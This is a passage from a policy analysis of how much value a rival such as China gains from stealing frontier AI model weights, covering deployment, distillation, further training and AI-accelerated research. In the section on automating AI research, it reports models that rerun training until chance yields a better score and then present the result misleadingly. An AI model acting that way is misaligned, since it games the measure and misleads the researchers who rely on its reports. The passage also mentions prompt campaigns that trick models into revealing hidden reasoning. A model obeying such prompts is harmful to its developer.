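*N* × (*S* − *A*)² / 2*r*

where *S* − *A* is the capability gap at the theft and *r* is the thief's yearly progress.

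Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without controls the gap would be 7 points and the thief would improve by 14 points a year, so the copy would stay useful for six months. Now suppose controls halve the chips available, slow the thief to 10 points a year, and have already widened the gap to 8 points. The copy's useful life rises to almost ten months. For a thief who wants to run as many copies as possible, the total gain falls by 9%, because having half the chips slightly outweighs the longer life and wider gap. For a thief who needs only a few dozen chips and can get them despite the controls, the total gain rises by 83%.

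In this example, controls do little to reduce the value of a theft for mass use, and they make a theft for espionage or hacking much more valuable. The first result depends on the numbers chosen, but the second holds as long as controls slow the rival at all. Controls also keep the rival's own models weaker, so this is not an argument against them, but a country that relies on them has more reason to protect its weights.

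A thief also has to take chips from other work. Chips running the stolen model can't be used to train a new one, which slows the thief's own progress. The slowdown is smaller if the stolen model replaces a domestic one on chips that already serve users, or if it runs on Huawei's chips, which Chinese companies have had trouble using for training. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. The competition for chips is greatest when a thief uses the stolen model for AI research, which also needs chips for experiments.

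### The engineers

A thief first has to work out how the parts of the model fit together. The weights give the size of each part, but not every operation that connects them. K3, for example, replaces a common mathematical function with a new one, and such a function may leave no trace in the weights. A thief without the developer's code would have to find such details by trial and error, though a badly wrong guess would quickly show up as nonsense in the output.

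Small mistakes are harder to find. When LMSYS's engineers adapted their software for K3, an early version used a slightly wrong formula in one step. Every answer looked correct while the model's internal memory gradually drifted. The engineers also had to write new code for most of the model's unusual parts, including its system for storing conversations. Moonshot and Nvidia helped them, but a thief would get no such help from an American developer. Most of the existing software did work for K3's predecessor, because it resembled models that LMSYS already supported. How long a thief needs therefore depends partly on how unusual the stolen model is.

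To move a model from Nvidia's or Google's chips to Huawei's, engineers must also rewrite the small programs that perform each calculation on the chip, and may have to convert the weights to a number format that the new chip handles well. Huawei's software for this, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often found it unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sent its own engineers to customers to help adapt their code. According to Epoch AI, even with such help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia.

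Inference is easier, and Huawei's position has improved. Its Ascend 950 chip has hardware support for CUDA's style of programming. Chinese laboratories increasingly use domestic chips, according to Epoch AI, though they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Moonshot serves K3 to the public, so China has engineers who can run models of that size. AI can also do some of the work. Moonshot says an early version of K3 wrote most of the improvements to the low-level chip programs late in K3's development.

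The thief would also need software that lets the model use tools, search files and keep track of long tasks. Moonshot warns that K3's answers can become very unstable if this software doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it, and a closed model may have similar quirks that only its developer knows. But a Chinese laboratory would not have to write the software from scratch, because such software can work with another company's model. Moonshot ran some of its K3 tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool for Claude.

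A laboratory like Moonshot or DeepSeek would probably need weeks or a few months to get a stolen model running, depending on how unusual the model is. If a copy is useful for six months and takes two months to get running, the thief loses more than half of its total value.

A state without such laboratories would find it harder. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that many countries could run advanced models but could not train them at the leaders' pace. But they are describing countries that get models legitimately, with published software and documentation. vLLM's guide gives the commands that start K3 on two H200 servers, but nobody publishes a guide for a stolen American model. A small state could buy the chips for one copy and hire a few specialists, but it would have to solve problems that Moonshot's and LMSYS's engineers have already solved for K3. The state might do better to download K3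 unless the stolen model were much better at the job the state needed it for.

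## Does a stolen model speed up a rival's own training?

A stolen model used only to answer questions adds nothing once the rival's own models match it, which takes about six months in the GPT-5.5 example. But if the rival used it to build those models, part of the benefit remains. A rival that reaches a given level three months early can also start its next model three months early, and it keeps that head start after it stops using the stolen model.

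A rival could train its own models on the stolen model's answers (distillation), continue training the stolen weights, study them to learn the developer's methods, or use the model to do research.

### Distillation with and without the weights

Chinese companies already distil American models through paid services. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways a stronger model can help train a weaker one. It can write examples for the weaker model to imitate, reveal its step-by-step reasoning for the same purpose, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite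 takes a very capable grader.

Having the weights makes it easier to train another model to imitate the stolen one. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give one word 60% and another 30%, but a paying customer usually sees only the chosen word. A thief with the weights can record all the probabilities and train another model to match them, so that model learns more from each example. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that distillation traditionally worked this way. This method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

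The thief also gets the model's complete reasoning, which many American companies hide from customers. CNAS warns that users can trick models into revealing it, and cites one campaign in which Google counted more than 100,000 prompts aimed at doing so. But Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers obtain the full hidden reasoning or the probabilities. The developer also can't limit or cut off the thief's use of the copy.

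A thief who distils from a stolen model has to supply the chips, whereas a Chinese company that distils through a paid service gets its answers from American chips. But producing the answers takes only a modest amount of computing. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude, which Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the cautious speed assumed earlier for Huawei's chips, 6,400 of them could produce that many tokens in one to three days.

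### How much does distillation help?

The strongest official claim comes from a September 2026 joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The three American agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and write that it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines".

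The agencies don't say how much shorter, and some of the details are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they name none. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3, so the data could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

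CNAS infers from the companies' behaviour that distillation works, since fierce competitors who know the technology well would be unlikely to put this much effort into something useless. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

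Sokhansanj replies that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to models near the frontier. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's best. This is a good reason to doubt that the volume of distillation determines a model's quality. It is weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek depends on distillation, because Anthropic could count only the use of its own models. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had also harvested answers from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, and a few well-chosen grades may improve a model more than many ordinary answers.

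CNAS also overstates the volume. It compares the tokens taken from Claude with the examples DeepSeek used to teach R1 by imitation, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the Claude tokens would exceed those examples "by orders of magnitude", but by Lambert's estimate a third would be 8 to 21 times as large. If all exchanges were about equally long, DeepSeek's own share would be only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples contained.

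Few tests have directly measured how much distillation helps. CNAS cites limited tests by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. To measure the effect on a leading Chinese model, researchers would have to train it twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says outsiders have neither the data nor the base model, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even Just Security's article arguing for sanctions on distillers acknowledges that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

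Hacking offers a rough natural experiment on how much distillation helps, because American companies block many dangerous requests, so distillers see few good answers to them. On the test with 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the best American models 76.2%, a much wider gap than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned mainly from Claude's answers on permitted subjects. If so, distillation accounts for a good part of K3's strength in other areas. But Moonshot may have put less work into hacking, and if Anthropic was right about GLM-5.3 in September, a Chinese company could reach a high level in hacking despite the blocks.

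Distillation probably helps Chinese companies a good deal, though nobody has shown whether it saves them weeks or many months. A rival that gains from limited, monitored access to a strong model would gain more from the unlimited access that stolen weights give. But as long as it can buy the model's answers, theft adds only the difference between the two kinds of access. That difference is largest for unreleased models and for abilities that the developer blocks. It also grows as American companies get better at stopping distillation, which makes their weights more attractive to steal.

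### Training the stolen weights further

A rival could also skip distillation and build its next model directly from the stolen one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a thief can adapt a stolen model without doing any research of its own. In the earlier formula, the rival would start from *S*, the stolen model's level, instead of *A*. If it then improved its models at its usual rate, it would keep the whole initial gap as a head start for as long as it could build on the same weights.

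Training a stolen model further is harder than running it. Training needs several times as much memory, because the chips must also store the planned changes to each parameter, and Chinese companies have had trouble training on Huawei's chips. The rival's engineers would also be working with a design they did not choose and do not fully understand. When the rival later trained a new model from scratch, it could carry over only what it had distilled from the stolen one.

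A rival might not need the whole stolen model. Much of a recent model's skill at coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which companies apply after the model has learned to predict text. The rival could try to distil only the results of that stage into its own base model. If reinforcement learning accounts for most of the stolen model's advantage, the rival would get most of the benefit in a smaller model that it already knows how to run. But it would have to use the large model itself if the advantage comes mainly from training a very large network to predict text. It isn't clear which will be true of future models.

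### Learning how the developer works

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat algorithmic insights as a separate target from weights. They mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new network design, a way to select training data, or a method that makes a finished model run faster. Weights don't record which experiments failed or how the developer chose its data, and a rival needs to know both to train the next model.

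Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a developer can apply a stolen insight to one model after another, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later model more useful.

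Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make each unit of computing power go about three times as far every year. If stolen methods put a rival six months ahead of where its own research would be, it could train as though it had 1.7 times as many chips (the square root of three). That would be a large gain for a country short of chips, but it would add little for a rival with very few. The advantage lasts until the rival's researchers would have found the same methods themselves, or until better methods replace them.

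Insights are also harder to protect than weights. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) compares a month's most valuable secrets, about a kilobyte of text, with two terabytes of weights, and estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company could repeat such secrets from memory. This supports Banerjee's suspicion that a state able to steal the weights already has many of the secrets. Having the secrets makes the weights more valuable, because they help the state's engineers run and improve the stolen model. But we shouldn't attribute everything such a state knows to the weights.

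### A stolen researcher

The best-known account of a rival using stolen weights for research is a forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In its scenario, a Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind a leading American company, OpenBrain, in 2026. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, and China steals the weights in February.

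By August, DeepCent is running Agent-2 and training it further. It is now only two months behind OpenBrain, but it progresses at half the pace, mainly because it has less computing power. China as a whole has 10% of the world's total, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. DeepCent's AI makes its algorithmic research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain's newer models. The Chinese government expects the gap to widen again.

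Although the lag is shorter in months, it represents more research because OpenBrain is working much faster. Before the theft, AI was making its algorithmic research one and a half to two times as fast, so a six-month lead equalled nine to twelve months of research by humans working without AI. Between June and August, the speed-up rises from 10 to 25 times, so a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months of research at that human pace. In this scenario, the theft keeps China in the race but doesn't stop the gap in capability from growing.

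In *AI 2027*, China steals only one model, partly because OpenBrain's later models are too large to take quickly. Size would protect them less if a much smaller copy could carry most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, and repeated thefts would then be more plausible than the scenario assumes.

### How much does AI speed up research now?

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI had automated some of the work, but people remained involved. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, by the end of November Google DeepMind was attributing Gemini's recent advances to AI's help in building its successors. AI agents already controlled some of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Both statements can be true, since AI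 can contribute a lot to a new model before it measurably changes the overall pace of research and development. The report is more careful, but it came first, and Google DeepMind released newer models in between.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, a group that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the group. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

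The estimate depends on which models METR counted. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Mowshowitz's (2026) *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. Those are also the models that a thief would most want for research, as Banerjee argued.

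Even the best public models are still poor independent researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of accelerator time each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. After adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then presented the result misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the human method's paper during training also failed to match that method.

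These results are consistent with a real speed-up at Anthropic, where experienced researchers choose the problems and check the work. A thief would need such people too, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have them. A model stolen to do AI research would be worth much less to a state that has no AI industry and so lacks these people.

### What a speed-up would be worth

Suppose a Chinese laboratory improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 7 points in six months. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If a stolen model makes research on algorithms *m* times as fast for six months, and computing power grows as before, the extra progress is

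7 × ½ × (*m* − 1) points

A speed-up of 1.2 adds 0.7 points, which would normally take the laboratory 18 days. A speed-up of 2 adds 3.5 points, or three months' progress.

Scarce chips reduce the gain in two ways. The laboratory can't run all the experiments that the model proposes, and the chips that run the model are not available for other research. Suppose that the first effect halves the speed-up, so that 1.2 becomes 1.1 and 2 becomes 1.5. Suppose also that running the model takes a tenth of the laboratory's research chips and that total progress falls in proportion:

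| Extra progress in six months | Speed-up of 1.2 | Speed-up of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough chips | 0.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Too few chips for all the experiments | 0.35 points | 1.75 points |
| Too few, and a tenth of them running the model | −0.4 points | 0.9 points |

With the larger speed-up, the laboratory would still gain about three weeks by running the stolen model, but with the smaller one it would do better not to run it. Assuming a proportional loss probably overstates the harm, because a laboratory would take chips from its least useful work first. The share of progress that comes from algorithms is also uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that each year algorithms bring a threefold gain and training compute grows fivefold, which makes the algorithms' share about 40%.

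The right value of *m* is also lower than the speed-up the model gives its maker, because the laboratory would otherwise use the AI tools it already has. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and the American agencies found that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for software development. If a stolen model would make research twice as fast as people working alone, and the laboratory's existing tools already make it 1.6 times as fast, the theft speeds up research by a factor of only 1.25.

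For a released model, then, 1.2 seems more realistic than 2. An unreleased model that had greatly accelerated its maker's research could be worth far more. The fivefold speed-up Banerjee imagined would add 14 points in six months, twice the laboratory's normal progress, if chips were plentiful. The calculation also leaves out how each improved model helps build the next. That feedback adds little over six months when the speed-up is small, but in *AI 2027* it raises OpenBrain's speed-up from threefold in January to tenfold in June.
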